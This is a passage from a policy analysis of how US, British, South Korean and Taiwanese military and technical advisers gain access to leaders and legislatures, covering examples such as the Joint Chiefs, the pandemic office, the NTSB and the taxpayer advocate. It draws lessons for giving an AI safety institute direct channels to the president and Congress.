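The chairman's term is four years, but the president can dismiss the chairman or any of the other chiefs at any time and for any reason. On the evening of February 21, 2025, Trump fired the chairman, General CQ Brown, 16 months into his term. Defense Secretary Pete Hegseth dismissed the head of the Navy, Admiral Lisa Franchetti, the same day. Hours earlier, lawmakers of both parties had written to Hegseth asking for more openness about such removals, according to Military Times' *Trump fires Joint Chiefs chairman, Navy head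 in DOD leadership purge* (2025).

Hegseth gave no reason for dismissing Franchetti. On Brown, he told Fox News only that a president should be able to pick his adviser and that Brown was "not the right man for the moment", according to CBS News' *Here are the military and civilian leaders who've been fired, forced out*.

Trump replaced Brown as chairman of the Joint Chiefs of Staff with Dan Caine, a retired lieutenant general. The law normally requires a chairman to have been vice chairman, a service chief or a combatant commander. Caine had held none of these posts, but the president may waive the requirement in the national interest. The statute therefore gives the office of an independent military adviser much more protection than it gives the officeholder.

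Congress responded in the defense law of December 2025 by adding a subsection to section 151. If the president removes or transfers a member of the Joint Chiefs before the member's term ends, the president must notify Congress and state the reason within five days after the removal takes effect. The same law has a similar rule for the services' top military lawyers, three of whom Hegseth had also dismissed in February, according to Defense One's *Pentagon would have to explain future JAG firings under NDAA provision* (2025). Neither rule limits the grounds for dismissal or delays it. The new subsection doesn't require a detailed reason, so "loss of confidence" might be enough.

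The first prominent test came within months, when Hegseth asked General Randy George, the Army chief of staff, to step down and retire immediately, CBS News reported on April 2, 2026. George's term would normally have run until 2027. An unnamed source told CBS News that Hegseth wanted someone who would carry out his and Trump's vision for the Army (*Hegseth ousts Army Chief of Staff Gen. Randy George*).

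It is unclear whether Trump sent Congress a notice. If he did, it did not satisfy its recipients. *Congress pushes Army leaders for answers on ouster of top general* (Schogol, 2026) reports that two weeks later, members of the House committees on the armed services and on appropriations were still asking why George had gone. The Army's civilian secretary had learned of the request while on vacation, and the acting chief of staff told the members to ask Hegseth. Senators did so on April 30. The Washington Examiner's *Hegseth declines to specify George’s removal, cites ties to Biden’s military culture* (2026) reports that Hegseth said he never discussed why officers had to leave, out of respect for them, but added that it was difficult to change the department's culture with the people who had been part of it.

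A policy of never giving reasons is hard to reconcile with a law that requires the reason to be stated. The administration might argue that the law does not apply, because it covers a chief whom the president "removes," whereas George formally retired at the secretary's request. The administration may also have notified the committee chairs confidentially. Either way, the public and many legislators got no explanation, and the subsection sets no penalty for failing to give one.

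It is unclear whether the officers were dismissed for giving unwelcome advice. Before taking office, Hegseth had attacked Brown over diversity programs, and other accounts of the dismissals mention leaks or ties to the previous administration. Either way, unexplained removals can affect the advice officers give. Representative Austin Scott, a Republican, told Army leaders that removing generals without justification could discourage other officers from speaking honestly. A chief who wants to write directly to the president must first inform Hegseth, and has seen other officers dismissed under him.

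The notice rule is also limited to the eight members of the Joint Chiefs. In October 2026 Hegseth fired Lieutenant General Brett Sylvia, the Joint Staff's director for strategy, plans and policy. Sylvia was the second person forced out of that post in about a year. An official told CBS News that he had leaked classified information. By then nearly two dozen senior military leaders had left under Hegseth, almost all without a public explanation, according to CBS News' *Hegseth fires Pentagon's top military planner*. The planning director prepares much of what the chairman takes to the president, so replacing that officer can change the advice the president receives even if the chairman stays.

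Bills before Congress would extend the rule to certain other generals and admirals. According to the Congressional Research Service's *FY2027 NDAA* (2026), the House and Senate committee versions of the next defense law would both require notice within five days when one of these officers leaves early. The Senate version would also require a fuller report within 30 days, including the reason and the status of any investigation.

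### Britain, South Korea and Taiwan

Britain's chief of the defence staff is the professional head of the armed forces and the government's principal military adviser. The chief is not a member of the National Security Council, but when David Cameron created it in May 2010, Downing Street announced that the chief, the heads of the intelligence agencies and other senior officials would attend "as required". No act of Parliament sets up the council or gives the chief a place at it.

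South Korea has more law on the subject, but the result is similar. Its constitution establishes a National Security Council to advise the president, who chairs it. Under the National Security Council Act, the members include the prime minister, the defense minister, several other ministers and the head of the intelligence service. For the chairman of the Joint Chiefs of Staff, the act instead lets the president call him to attend and speak when necessary, in wording close to the American statute of 2016.

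Of the four countries, Taiwan comes closest to guaranteeing a military officer a seat. The law that organizes its National Security Council lists the chief of the general staff, the country's most senior officer, among the people who attend, together with the vice president, the premier and the ministers of defense, foreign affairs and finance. The president can invite others, but the chief does not need an invitation. The council only advises, however. Under the same law, its resolutions serve as a reference for the president, who makes the decision.

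## Civilian technical officials with seats or direct access

In December 2022 Congress made the director of a new White House pandemic office a full member of the National Security Council (NSC), a status it has never given a military officer. The post is the closest precedent for giving the head of an AI safety institute an NSC seat, because the director is a specialist in a technical danger, runs a small office rather than a department, and cannot regulate companies. By mid-2025 the office had no staff, although the law that created it had not changed.

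### The pandemic office

Congress created the Office of Pandemic Preparedness and Response Policy in response to mistakes in handling Covid-19. Under the U.S. Code's *Office of Pandemic Preparedness and Response Policy*, its director is the president's principal adviser on pandemics and belongs to the NSC and the Domestic Policy Council. The director coordinates the departments' preparations, leads a working group of their representatives, and makes sure the government acts on lessons from its exercises. Every two years the director must report to the president and two congressional committees on biological threats and gaps in the government's plans.

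On paper, the pandemic director has greater rights than the chairman of the Joint Chiefs of Staff, because the White House memorandum of January 2025 lists the director as a member of the National Security Council and the chairman as a non-voting adviser.

The statute is much weaker on the office itself. It caps the staff at 25 employees but sets no minimum, and it gives the president no deadline for appointing a director. It "authorizes" other agencies to give the director information but does not require them to. Goodman reports in *Trump administration sidelines key pandemic preparedness office* that Congress also provided no budget. Paul Friedrichs, the first director, estimated that the office needed about $6.8 million to do everything the law required, but Congress never appropriated the money because it was funding the government through stopgap measures. Friedrichs relied on staff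 on loan from other agencies, which kept paying their salaries.

The office still did a good deal of work under President Biden. After bird flu appeared in American dairy cattle in March 2024, Friedrichs held daily, and later weekly, calls with the health and agriculture agencies so that they would work from the same facts. The staff also wrote a playbook for responding to biological incidents. NOTUS's *The White House Is Back in the Pandemic Preparedness Game. Barely* puts the office's peak size at 15 people in 2024, while an article in Think Global Health by a former leader of the office gives more than 20.

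Donald Trump said during the 2024 campaign that he expected to disband the office. He could not abolish it without Congress, and the memorandum he signed on the first day of his second term kept its director on the list of NSC members. But he did not appoint a director. Six staff members remained when his term began, and all of them had left by the end of June 2025, according to Think Global Health.

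Some news reports described Gerald Parker, a biosecurity expert, as the office's new head, and NOTUS still does. Think Global Health disputes this, and Goodman gives Parker's title as senior director for biosecurity and pandemic response, an NSC staff post. The White House therefore had a pandemic specialist for several months, but not in the position Congress created. Parker attended meetings on bird flu and resigned in July 2025.

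The office stayed empty for about a year. In early July 2026, during a large Ebola outbreak in Congo and after a record measles outbreak in the United States, the administration borrowed Sara Brenner from the health department to lead it. Brenner had no staff. A second specialist, Rachel Idowu, returned to the NSC staff. KFF's *Key Global Health Positions and Officials in the U.S. Government* still listed Brenner as director of the pandemic office on November 10. Three weeks later the health secretary made her acting head of the Food and Drug Administration, according to ABC News' *What to know about acting FDA Commissioner Dr. Sara Brenner* (2026). It is unclear whether she will also keep the pandemic post.

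A statutory seat therefore guarantees very little if the president can leave it vacant. The office's second report to Congress was due at the end of June 2026, when the office had nobody to write it. Even the Belfer Center's *The U.S. National Security Council (NSC)*, published in April 2025, omits the pandemic director from its list of statutory members.

The statute kept the office in legal existence even without staff, so the administration could revive it by borrowing one official. An earlier White House pandemic unit had no such law behind it, and Trump disbanded it in 2018. The statute also let members of Congress object that the president was ignoring a law rather than merely rearranging his staff, as Senator Patty Murray, who co-wrote it, did in 2025. Still, the administration restaffed the office only in response to new outbreaks.

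The effect of the vacancy is harder to determine. A 2025 executive order gave the White House science office up to 180 days to issue new rules on research that could make pathogens more dangerous. More than a year later, the office had not issued them, and a former official told NOTUS that the people working on them kept leaving. That is one person's explanation, and the rules might have been late even with a full staff.

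One case also cannot show whether NSC membership helped the office while it was working. The calls, the playbook and the stockpiling of medicines needed staff and the president's backing, but not a vote. The case does not establish that presidents in general neglect such posts, since Trump had opposed this office before he took over. An indifferent president might have appointed someone because the law created a vacancy.

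### Cyber, drug, energy and science officials

The national cyber director has a weaker place at the NSC but has recently had more influence. Congress created the post in January 2021 and listed the director only as someone the president may designate to attend NSC meetings. The U.S. Code section *National Cyber Director* makes the director the president's principal adviser on cybersecurity policy. The director also offers advice to the NSC and its staff "for their consideration", reviews agencies' budget proposals, and reports to Congress every year. The president appoints the director with the Senate's consent and can dismiss them at will.

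DeBacker (2021), in *How the President Can Shape the Role and Oversight*, argues that the director is legally just another presidential adviser. The president can leave the post vacant, choose not to consult the director about cybersecurity, or prefer someone else's advice. In the executive branch's view, Congress could not constitutionally require otherwise. If that view is right, Congress can create an office for an AI adviser and specify what the adviser should know, but it cannot make the president listen. The argument applies less to a right to submit written findings, because the president could still ignore them.

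Senate confirmation makes a practical difference because a president may delegate his own legal powers to a department head or a Senate-confirmed official, but not to an ordinary White House aide. DeBacker suggests, for example, that the president could give the cyber director the power to require companies to report foreign cyberattacks. The pandemic statute does not require Senate confirmation for its director.

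The cyber director's office reportedly drafted much of the June 2026 order on AI security, though it had no guaranteed place at the NSC. The pandemic office did have a guaranteed place but was empty at the time. The comparison is only suggestive, because the subjects and the president's priorities differed.

Closeness to the president can also reduce outside scrutiny. Goodman reports that the public could request the pandemic office's records, but not the NSC's. Yet DeBacker argues that the cyber office is exempt from the Freedom of Information Act because it only advises and assists the president, and a court might apply the same reasoning to the pandemic office. An AI institute moved into the White House could gain access to the president but become less able to inform everyone else.

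Of these officials, the drug control director has the strongest rights outside the meeting room. In 1988, a temporary clause first addressed the director's attendance at the NSC. The U.S. Code (2012) had a similar clause, under which the director "may" attend. The 2016 rewrite of the NSC statute made the director's attendance, like the chairman's, depend on the president's designation.

The director's more useful right is to review agencies' drug budgets. Under the U.S. Code's *Appointment and duties of Director and Deputy Directors*, each agency with a part in drug policy sends its draft drug budget to the director at the same time as to its own superiors. If the director finds the request inadequate, the director states in writing what funding and programs would make it adequate, and the agency must include them in its submission to the White House budget office. The director then tells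 Congress in writing whether the submission contains enough money.

If a health agency asks for $40 million for addiction treatment and the director thinks the national strategy requires $60 million, the agency has to submit the higher figure. It may explain in an appendix how the change would affect its other work. The president can still ask Congress for less, but Congress will have the director's written judgment, which the agency's superiors cannot suppress.

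The director can also hold up budget changes during the year. An agency needs the director's approval before it asks Congress to let it move more than $5 million, or 10% of a program's money, out of its drug budget. If the director does not answer within 30 days, the request counts as approved. The agency's head can appeal a refusal to the president. These rules give other officials a reason to consult the director before they decide, which an invitation to a meeting does not. The rules also depend on someone holding the post, and the president can dismiss the director at any time.

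The secretary of energy has been a member of the NSC by law since 2007, according to notes in the U.S. Code. The secretary runs the department responsible for the country's nuclear weapons laboratories, so a cabinet member represents their large technical staff on the council. The scientists have no right to attend, and the secretary decides how to present their findings.

The US testing center for AI lacks even this indirect place, because the commerce secretary is not a statutory member of the NSC and was not among the members Trump added in January 2025. Unless the national security adviser invites the secretary, nobody in the center's line of command will attend. Adding the secretary would be a smaller change than adding the center's director, but the center would still depend on an official whose main job is trade and industry.

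The president's science adviser directs the White House Office of Science and Technology Policy. Under the U.S. Code's *Director; Associate Directors*, the director advises the president on the scientific side of issues "that require attention at the highest levels of Government", including national security. Under the code's *Additional functions of Director* (2020), the director is to advise the National Security Council on such matters "at the request of" the council. So the director can take an unrequested warning to the president but has no corresponding right to put it before the council.

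Many presidents have also given the director of the Office of Science and Technology Policy the separate title of assistant to the president for science and technology. The Congressional Research Service's *Office of Science and Technology Policy* (2016) explains that Congress can require the director to testify, but that the assistant may decline on the grounds of executive privilege or the separation of powers. An AI institute's director who was also an assistant to the president would face a conflict between the two roles if Congress asked about an unpublished test result.

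### Intelligence advice and the pull of policy

The director of national intelligence is a different comparison, because the director's job at the NSC is to assess, not to recommend. Congress created the post in 2004 to lead the intelligence agencies, after intelligence failures before the September 11 attacks. When the council considers sanctions, the director can say how a foreign government is likely to respond, but should leave the choice of sanctions to others. The role resembles Pielke's science arbiter.

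Assessments can still shift to suit policy. Sherman Kent, a historian who later led the CIA's work on intelligence estimates, wrote in 1949 that analysts must be close enough to policymakers to know what they need, but may lose their objectivity if they get too close. A seat would help an institute learn what policymakers need, but would increase the risk to its objectivity.

Joshua Rovner, a political scientist, examined both dangers in *Fixing the Facts* (2011). His cases include American intelligence during the Vietnam War, estimates of Soviet forces under Presidents Nixon and Ford, and American and British intelligence before the 2003 invasion of Iraq. In 1964, CIA analysts doubted that the loss of South Vietnam would quickly bring the rest of Southeast Asia under communist rule. They remained independent, but President Johnson's administration largely ignored them.

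Three years later the administration needed to persuade the public that the war was going well. The military command in Saigon wanted an estimate of enemy strength below 300,000. CIA analysts included part-time militias and arrived at a figure closer to 500,000. The CIA director, Richard Helms, eventually accepted an estimate that left the militias out. In January 1968 the scale of the Tet Offensive shocked the American public.

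In 1969 Helms gave way again. Defense Secretary Melvin Laird had said publicly that the Soviet Union was seeking the ability to destroy American nuclear forces in a first strike, but a draft estimate judged this unlikely. Helms deleted that judgment after one of Laird's assistants pointed out the contradiction. The State Department's intelligence bureau used its right to dissent and restored the judgment in a footnote. The footnote kept readers from mistaking the edited text for a unanimous view, though it did not protect Helms from pressure.

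Rovner's explanation is mainly about domestic politics. Leaders who have publicly committed to a disputed policy have a strong reason to want intelligence agencies on their side, because the agencies seem to know things that critics do not. Without such a commitment, leaders can ignore bad news. On this account, an AI institute would be most at risk after a president had publicly declared a model safe or too dangerous to release.

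In the best-known case, the intelligence agencies issued an estimate in October 2002, after about three weeks' work, that Iraq had chemical and biological weapons and was rebuilding its nuclear program. Vice President Dick Cheney had already said in August that there was "no doubt" about Iraq's weapons. After the invasion, inspectors found no stockpiles and no revived nuclear program.

Investigators disagreed with Rovner, who regards the episode as politicization. The Senate Intelligence Committee reported in 2004 that most of the estimate's main judgments either overstated the underlying intelligence or lacked support in it, but it found no evidence that officials had pressured analysts to change them. In 2005, a presidential commission reached a similar conclusion about pressure, but added that the atmosphere had not encouraged analysts to doubt the prevailing view. The disagreement is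 partly about whether politicization requires direct pressure, since analysts who know the president's public position may adjust their judgments without being told to.

The commission also criticized the president's daily intelligence briefings, which it found more alarmist and less nuanced than the estimate itself. A short private briefing from an institute with direct access would reach the leader without a minister's editing, but also without other experts' objections. Experts raised such objections in 2002, when the State Department's bureau disputed the nuclear judgment and Energy Department specialists doubted that aluminum tubes bought by Iraq were meant for enriching uranium. The classified estimate included both disagreements, but the public version concealed much of the doubt.

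The British government published a dossier on Iraq in September 2002 with the authority of the Joint Intelligence Committee, whose members include intelligence chiefs and senior policy officials. The Butler Review, an official inquiry, concluded in 2004 that the dossier had placed more weight on the intelligence than it could bear. The review recommended that the committee's chair be someone "demonstrably beyond influence", and so probably in their last job before retirement. An AI institute director who hopes for a later post in government or at an AI company would not meet that standard.

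The British and American agencies both produced exaggerated public claims, although they differed in how close they were to policymakers, so distance alone is a poor safeguard. But Rovner chose episodes in which intelligence had become controversial, so his cases are better evidence of how distortion happens than of how often closeness causes it.

An official's seat does not protect the analysts who work under that official either. In spring 2025 the National Intelligence Council, which writes joint assessments for the director of national intelligence, contradicted the administration's claim that Venezuela's government was directing the gang Tren de Aragua. Tulsi Gabbard, then the director, dismissed the council's acting chair and his deputy in May. Her office said she was ending the politicization of intelligence. Emails that became public showed her acting chief of staff had asked analysts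 to revise the assessment so that nobody could use it against Gabbard or the president. The director of an AI safety institute could put similar pressure on testers in order to keep a seat.

### Britain's scientific advisers and the Covid-19 Inquiry

Britain relies more on giving senior officials regular access than on reserving seats for them by law. The government chief scientific adviser advises the prime minister and cabinet and leads a network of scientific advisers in the departments. The chief medical officer for England, who works in the health department, is the government's principal medical adviser. Both are civil servants who may attend meetings of ministers, but they are not cabinet members and do not vote.

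In an emergency, the UK government can convene the Scientific Advisory Group for Emergencies (SAGE) to support COBR, its emergency committee. The chief scientific adviser chairs SAGE, jointly with the chief medical officer when the emergency concerns health. Most of the other participants are government scientists and academics, whom the chairs select for the problem at hand. They review the evidence, agree on a joint view and state how confident they are in it. The chairs then take that view to ministers, so most of the scientists never speak to the ministers themselves.

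Covid-19 tested this arrangement severely. Patrick Vallance, the chief scientific adviser, and Chris Whitty, the chief medical officer, saw Prime Minister Boris Johnson frequently and stood beside him at televised briefings. Few technical advisers have had so much access to a head of government. The UK Covid-19 Inquiry, chaired by Heather Hallett, judged the response "too little, too late" in its November 2025 report on the government's decisions.

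The inquiry found that SAGE had produced high-quality advice at great speed. But ministers had not told the group clearly what they were trying to achieve, which limited the usefulness of that advice. Scientists can estimate how many infections a school closure would prevent, but they cannot say whether to close schools until ministers decide how much disruption they will accept and whether they aim to suppress the virus or to keep hospitals from running out of beds. A testing institute would have the same trouble if ministers asked whether a model was "safe enough" without defining the term.

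Access did not lead to early action. The inquiry called February 2020 a "lost month" and cited a modelled estimate that locking down England on March 16, a week earlier than actually happened, would have prevented about 23,000 deaths in the first wave. That estimate depends on assumptions about how people would have behaved. Ministers were also not solely responsible for the delay. SAGE had not been pressing for a full lockdown throughout early March, and Whitty told the inquiry that, with hindsight, the government had acted a little too late. Better access to the prime minister would not have corrected advice that itself lagged behind the spread of the virus.

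That autumn, by contrast, the advice reached the prime minister in time, but he was free to reject it. On September 21, SAGE put a "circuit breaker", a short lockdown, on a list of measures for ministers to consider introducing immediately. Johnson chose milder restrictions, and England entered a second national lockdown on November 5. The inquiry concluded that earlier action might have made that lockdown shorter or unnecessary.

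The government made other decisions without consulting the scientists. In August 2020 the Treasury subsidized restaurant meals through Eat Out to Help Out. Vallance and Whitty told the inquiry that nobody had consulted them before the government announced the program. The Treasury had treated it as an economic measure, although it encouraged people to gather indoors. Regular meetings with the prime minister could not help with a decision that another department was preparing. A rule requiring the Treasury to obtain scientific advice on measures likely to affect infections might have helped.

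Public closeness to ministers also caused problems for the advisers. Ministers often said that they were "following the science", which made political choices sound like technical conclusions. Whitty told the inquiry that he and Vallance had come to see the phrase as a millstone around their necks. SAGE's minutes did not appear regularly until late May 2020, so until then outsiders could not easily compare the scientists' advice with what ministers had done.

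The inquiry recommended that in future emergencies governments promptly publish technical advice and the minutes of expert groups, with exceptions for matters such as national security. It also called for a wider pool of experts and for the governments of Scotland, Wales and Northern Ireland to be able to attend SAGE from the start of an emergency. It recommended that Northern Ireland's chief medical officer become an independent adviser without management duties in the health department. An official who helps run a department may have to assess the results of its decisions, and an AI institute's director would have the same conflict if the job included promoting the country's AI industry.

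## How technical and military advisers reach the legislature

Advisers who cannot persuade the head of government may still be able to warn the legislature, which makes laws and controls spending. In the United States and Britain, however, officials who give evidence normally speak for the government, and their superiors may review what they plan to say. Legislatures have made exceptions for a few advisers whose unedited views they wanted. An adviser may have one or more of five routes to the legislature.

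| Route | What starts it | Example |
|---|---|---|
| Testimony on request | A committee asks | A general answers a senator's question about troop numbers |
| Unsolicited recommendation | The adviser decides to speak | A service chief tells Congress that a weapons program should end |
| Report without clearance | A law requires a report and bars superiors from editing it | The tax service's internal advocate lists taxpayers' worst problems |
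| Budget request copied to the legislature | The agency asks the president for money | Accident investigators send Congress the figure they sent the White House |
| Mandatory notice | An event named in a law | The president dismisses a service chief |

An institute that can only testify on request depends on legislators knowing what to ask. A director with the right to make unsolicited recommendations can raise a new danger, but only by choosing to anger the minister. An annual report required by law is less provocative because the director has no choice about sending it.

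### Clearance by the US budget office

The Office of Management and Budget (OMB), which prepares the president's budget, also reviews what agencies tell Congress about legislation. *OMB Circular No. A-19* (1979) says agencies must submit draft bills, testimony and written views on pending bills to OMB before they leave the executive branch. OMB shows each draft to other interested agencies, tries to settle any disagreements, and tells the submitting agency how the draft fits the president's program. Agencies should allow at least five working days for OMB to review testimony, and review of a complicated bill can take months.

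In *Legislative Coordination and Clearance*, OMB director Russell Vought (2025) describes one goal as an administration that "speaks with one voice" on legislation. This is useful because if the US testing center told Congress that a model was dangerous and the National Security Agency said it was not, legislators would have to work out whether the agencies disagreed or had tested different things.

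Formally, OMB clearance leaves agencies some room for dissent. When OMB objects to an agency's views on a bill, the agency must reconsider but may keep its position if it includes OMB's advice in full. It may not send Congress a draft bill that OMB considers contrary to the president's program. In practice, a department head who owes the job to the president has little reason to disagree publicly.

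The circular covers an agency's views on legislation, but not every fact the agency gives Congress. Suppose the US center wrote to a Senate committee that a new model had broken into a simulated hospital network in nine of ten attempts. The circular would not require clearance for that letter unless the center added that Congress should make testing compulsory. An agency may also draft a bill at a legislator's request without clearance if it tells OMB and makes clear that the draft does not commit the administration.

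Superiors in the department can still block a purely factual letter, just as officials could halt the US center's publications. In 2003 Congress was debating a prescription drug benefit for Medicare, the health program for older Americans. Richard Foster, Medicare's chief actuary, had estimates well above the ten-year cost of $395 billion that Congress was relying on. His superior, Thomas Scully, threatened to punish him if he gave them to legislators. Congress narrowly passed the bill, and about two months later the White House put the cost at $534 billion. After the benefit had become law, Congress's audit office concluded that the government should not have paid Scully's salary, because a spending law barred paying officials who blocked such communications.

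Some agencies have "bypass authority", a statutory right to send certain material to Congress without OMB's changes. According to the Congressional Research Service's *The Executive Budget Process* (2025), OMB acknowledges that such rights exist but does not publish a full list. Courthouse News reports that the D.C. Circuit ordered OMB to release its list to Public Citizen, a nonprofit that had sued for it. The memorandum OMB eventually released dates from 2001, so it is a poor guide to which agencies have these rights today.

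### Ministers' control of evidence in Britain

British civil servants who appear before a parliamentary committee represent their ministers and follow their directions. The Cabinet Office's guidance on this is *Giving Evidence to Select Committees* (2014), known as the Osmotherly Rules. The government's web page for the guidance, *Departmental evidence and response to select committees* (2010), lists the October 2014 text as the latest version.

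Officials may explain what a policy is, why ministers chose it and how well it has worked, but they should avoid discussing the merits of alternatives or the advice they gave ministers. Ministers should have a chance to clear written evidence. If a committee asks for a particular official, the minister normally agrees but may send someone else or appear in person.

These are the government's rules, and Parliament has never endorsed them, as Richard Vize notes in Civil Service World. A committee could still order a named official to attend and ask the House of Commons to enforce the order. The official would then have to appear, but would remain under the minister's instructions about what to say.

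UK AISI is part of a ministry, so the rules apply to its staff. If a committee asked whether the government should have delayed a model's release, the institute's director could describe the test results but should refer the rest of the question to the minister. Making the institute a separate public body would not necessarily change this, because the guidance extends the same principles to the staff of such bodies. The rules also bar departments from disciplining officials for giving evidence to a committee, and Parliament might treat such punishment as contempt.

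There are exceptions for officials with personal responsibility for money or projects. The official in charge of a major government project may tell a committee that a minister's intervention changed the project's cost or schedule, and may disclose the advice given at the time. Each department also has an accounting officer, usually its most senior civil servant, who answers to Parliament for its spending. If the accounting officer considers a minister's spending proposal improper, unworkable or poor value, the officer asks for a written direction. The minister can then go ahead, but the direction goes to the national auditor, who normally informs Parliament's Public Accounts Committee.

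This arrangement lets the minister decide but makes it hard to hide an official's objection. An AI institute could have a similar right. If ministers allowed a release despite a serious test result, the director could ask them to put the decision in writing and send a copy to a committee, in secret session if necessary.

### What the Joint Chiefs may tell Congress

Any member of the Joint Chiefs of Staff may make recommendations to Congress about the Defense Department after informing the secretary of defense. Members do not need the secretary's consent. They also do not have to inform the chairman, which they must do before advising the president. The 2025 amendment on removals left this right in place, according to the copy of section 151 at PolicyRisk, updated in April 2026.

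Congress created the right in August 1949, in the same law that strengthened the secretary's control over the services. It wanted the secretary to run the department without becoming Congress's only source of military advice. President Eisenhower, a former Army chief of staff, called the provision "legalized insubordination" and asked Congress to repeal it in 1958, but Congress kept it.

Chiefs rarely need to invoke the provision, because committees regularly call them to testify. Before the Senate Armed Services Committee approves nominees for senior military posts, it asks them to promise to give their personal views when asked, even if those views differ from the administration's. The promise is the committee's condition rather than a statutory duty, but an officer can cite it if a secretary complains about candid testimony.

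General Eric Shinseki, then the Army chief of staff, gave the best-known testimony of this kind on February 25, 2003, about three weeks before the invasion of Iraq. Senator Carl Levin asked how many troops an occupation would require. Shinseki deferred to the commanders in the region, but when Levin pressed him for a range, he estimated "something on the order of several hundred thousand soldiers". Two days later Paul Wolfowitz, the deputy defense secretary, told another committee that the estimate was "wildly off the mark".

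Shinseki retired that June at the end of a normal four-year term, though he is often said to have lost his job over this answer. Pentagon officials had already leaked the name of his intended successor in 2002. He was publicly rebuked for the answer and isolated within the department, whose civilian leaders stayed away from his retirement ceremony. His warning did not change the invasion plan. Congress had authorized the war four months before he testified, so legislators learned of his estimate when they had little left to decide. In 2006 General John Abizaid, who commanded American forces in the region, told the Senate committee that Shinseki had been right about the need for more troops after the invasion.

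Other officers have faced worse consequences for speaking to Congress. In October 1949, Admiral Louis Denfeld, the head of the Navy, criticized the administration's defense policy before a House committee. A law enacted two months earlier protected his right to make recommendations to Congress but did not protect his job, and he lost his post before the end of the month.

Both officers were testifying before committees, not using the right to make unsolicited recommendations. Senators already knew that an occupation was likely and whom to ask about it, but they may not know that a testing center has found something alarming in an unreleased model. The Senate also does not confirm the center's director, so senators have no nomination hearing at which to ask the director to promise to share personal views.

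### The transportation board's copies and the duty to reply

The National Transportation Safety Board is the closest American parallel to an AI safety institute with guaranteed access to Congress. It has five members, investigates transport accidents and recommends ways to prevent them, but cannot regulate. When it sends the president or the Office of Management and Budget a budget request, prepared testimony, a legislative recommendation or comments on a bill, the U.S. Code requires it to send Congress a copy at the same time. No other part of the government may require the board to submit these documents for review before Congress receives them.

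The right to copy Congress on budget requests matters because clearance normally keeps Congress from seeing what an agency originally asked for. If the board requested $160 million and the president proposed $145 million, Congress would see both figures. The president would not have to adopt the board's figure, and Congress could approve either amount or a different one.

The board may not always make full use of this right. In its budget document for fiscal 2024, it presented $145 million as "the NTSB's request." In its letter to Congress for fiscal 2026, it described the same amount as the president's request and thanked President Trump for his support. The board may have sent its own figure separately, or it may have agreed with the president's. But if an agency expects the White House to resent a higher request, it can avoid conflict by not making one.

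The National Transportation Safety Board (NTSB) can comment on bills without the OMB clearance that an ordinary agency would need. In December 2025, it used this freedom to criticize a section of a defense bill that Congress was about to pass. The section covered military helicopter flights near Washington's Reagan National Airport, where an Army helicopter and an airliner had collided that January, killing 67 people. The board's chair, Jennifer Homendy, called the section "a safety whitewash", according to Michigan Public's *NTSB warns that defense bill could undermine aviation safety changes* (2025). AVweb's *NTSB Warns Congress Over DCA Airspace Provision* describes a letter in which she objected that the section would let military officials waive a warning requirement and relied on collision alerts that do not work fully at low altitude.

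Congress passed the defense bill with the section included. The Senate then passed a separate bill, the ROTOR Act, which would remove part of the section and require aircraft to receive other aircraft's position signals, as the NTSB had recommended, according to the Senate Commerce Committee's *WTAS*. When a competing bill, the ALERT Act, left out that equipment requirement, the board published a comparison of both bills with its recommendations. The dispute continued in November 2026, when the Army planned to resume practice flights near the airport and the board's chief was pressing for safety fixes first, according to *NTSB chief presses for safety fixes before Army resumes flights near DCA* (Carter, 2026). The board could object publicly at every stage but had no power to decide the outcome.

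A second statute, in the U.S. Code, gives the board's recommendations more force by requiring the transportation secretary to answer each one in writing within 90 days. The secretary must accept the recommendation, accept part of it or refuse it, giving a timetable for whatever is accepted and reasons for whatever is refused. The board publishes the exchange online. For recommendations about airlines, the secretary must also report to Congress each year on unfinished work, missed deadlines and refusals.

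The Department of Transportation's *DOT Order 2000.2* (2026) shortens the reply deadline to 30 days when the board marks a recommendation as urgent. The head of the Coast Guard also has 90 days to reply, according to Counsel Stack's *Responses to safety recommendations*. Even 30 days could be too long for an AI model due for release next week, so a similar law for AI would need a deadline tied to the release date.

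The duty to reply does not guarantee prompt action. After a train collision in Connecticut in 1969, the board recommended technology that would stop a train automatically if its crew failed to. Congress required such systems only in 2008, after another fatal collision, and railroads did not finish installing them until the end of 2020. But public replies make it easier for legislators and journalists to identify who has delayed a recommendation and what reasons they gave.

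Unlike the NTSB, which is an independent agency, the US testing center belongs to a department. In this respect it is closer to the Federal Aviation Administration, whose administrator serves under the transportation secretary. According to OpenJurist's *49 USC 48109*, when the administrator sends the secretary, the president or OMB certain budget information or comments on legislation, Congress must receive a copy at the same time. The duty covers only specified parts of the aviation budget, but it shows that Congress can arrange to hear directly from a body without removing it from its department.

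### The taxpayer advocate and mandatory notices

The National Taxpayer Advocate works inside the Internal Revenue Service (IRS), the US tax agency, and helps people who have problems with it. The treasury secretary appoints the advocate, who reports to the head of the IRS. But under section 7803 of the tax code, the advocate sends two reports a year directly to the congressional tax committees. The IRS, the Treasury and the Office of Management and Budget may not review or comment on them beforehand.

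The law also requires one of the advocate's annual reports to cover the ten most serious problems that taxpayers face, what the IRS has done about earlier recommendations, and which officials are responsible for any failure to act. The advocate therefore cannot easily leave out an embarrassing subject to please the IRS commissioner. The commissioner must set up procedures for answering the advocate's recommendations within three months.

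Congress also tried to reduce the advocate's incentive to please the IRS. The advocate cannot have worked for the IRS in the two years before appointment, except in the advocate's own office, and must agree not to work for the IRS for five years after leaving. A similar rule for an AI institute would probably have to cover jobs at AI companies too. That could make it harder to recruit specialists, who often move between companies and government.

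Nina Olson, the advocate from 2001 to 2019, used the reports to criticize the IRS for hiring private companies to collect tax debts. The IRS ended that program in 2009, but Congress required a new one in 2015. Legislators had received her unedited view and were entitled to reject it.

The advocate reports on a fixed schedule, so a dangerous finding could have to wait for the next report. Inspectors general, who investigate waste and misconduct inside federal agencies, can reach Congress sooner. An inspector general who finds a "particularly serious or flagrant" problem must report it immediately to the agency's head, who then has seven days to send the report to Congress and may attach comments but not withhold it. If the same rule applied to the US center, the commerce secretary would have a week to add comments to a warning about a model and send it to Congress.

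A notice requirement depends on officials obeying it. The president must give Congress 30 days' notice and detailed reasons before removing an inspector general, but in January 2025 Trump dismissed about 17 without doing so. A federal judge ruled that September that Trump had broken the law but declined to reinstate them, partly because he could give the notice and dismiss them again. The rule for the Joint Chiefs is weaker because it requires notice only after a removal takes effect.

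### Britain's budget and climate watchdogs

Parliament has given two technical bodies much more independence than the Osmotherly Rules allow ordinary officials. The Office for Budget Responsibility (OBR) prepares official forecasts of the economy and public finances. The Budget Responsibility and National Audit Act 2011 gives it complete discretion over how it does this, subject to duties of objectivity, transparency and impartiality. It must publish its reports and lay them before Parliament, and it has a right to government information it reasonably needs.

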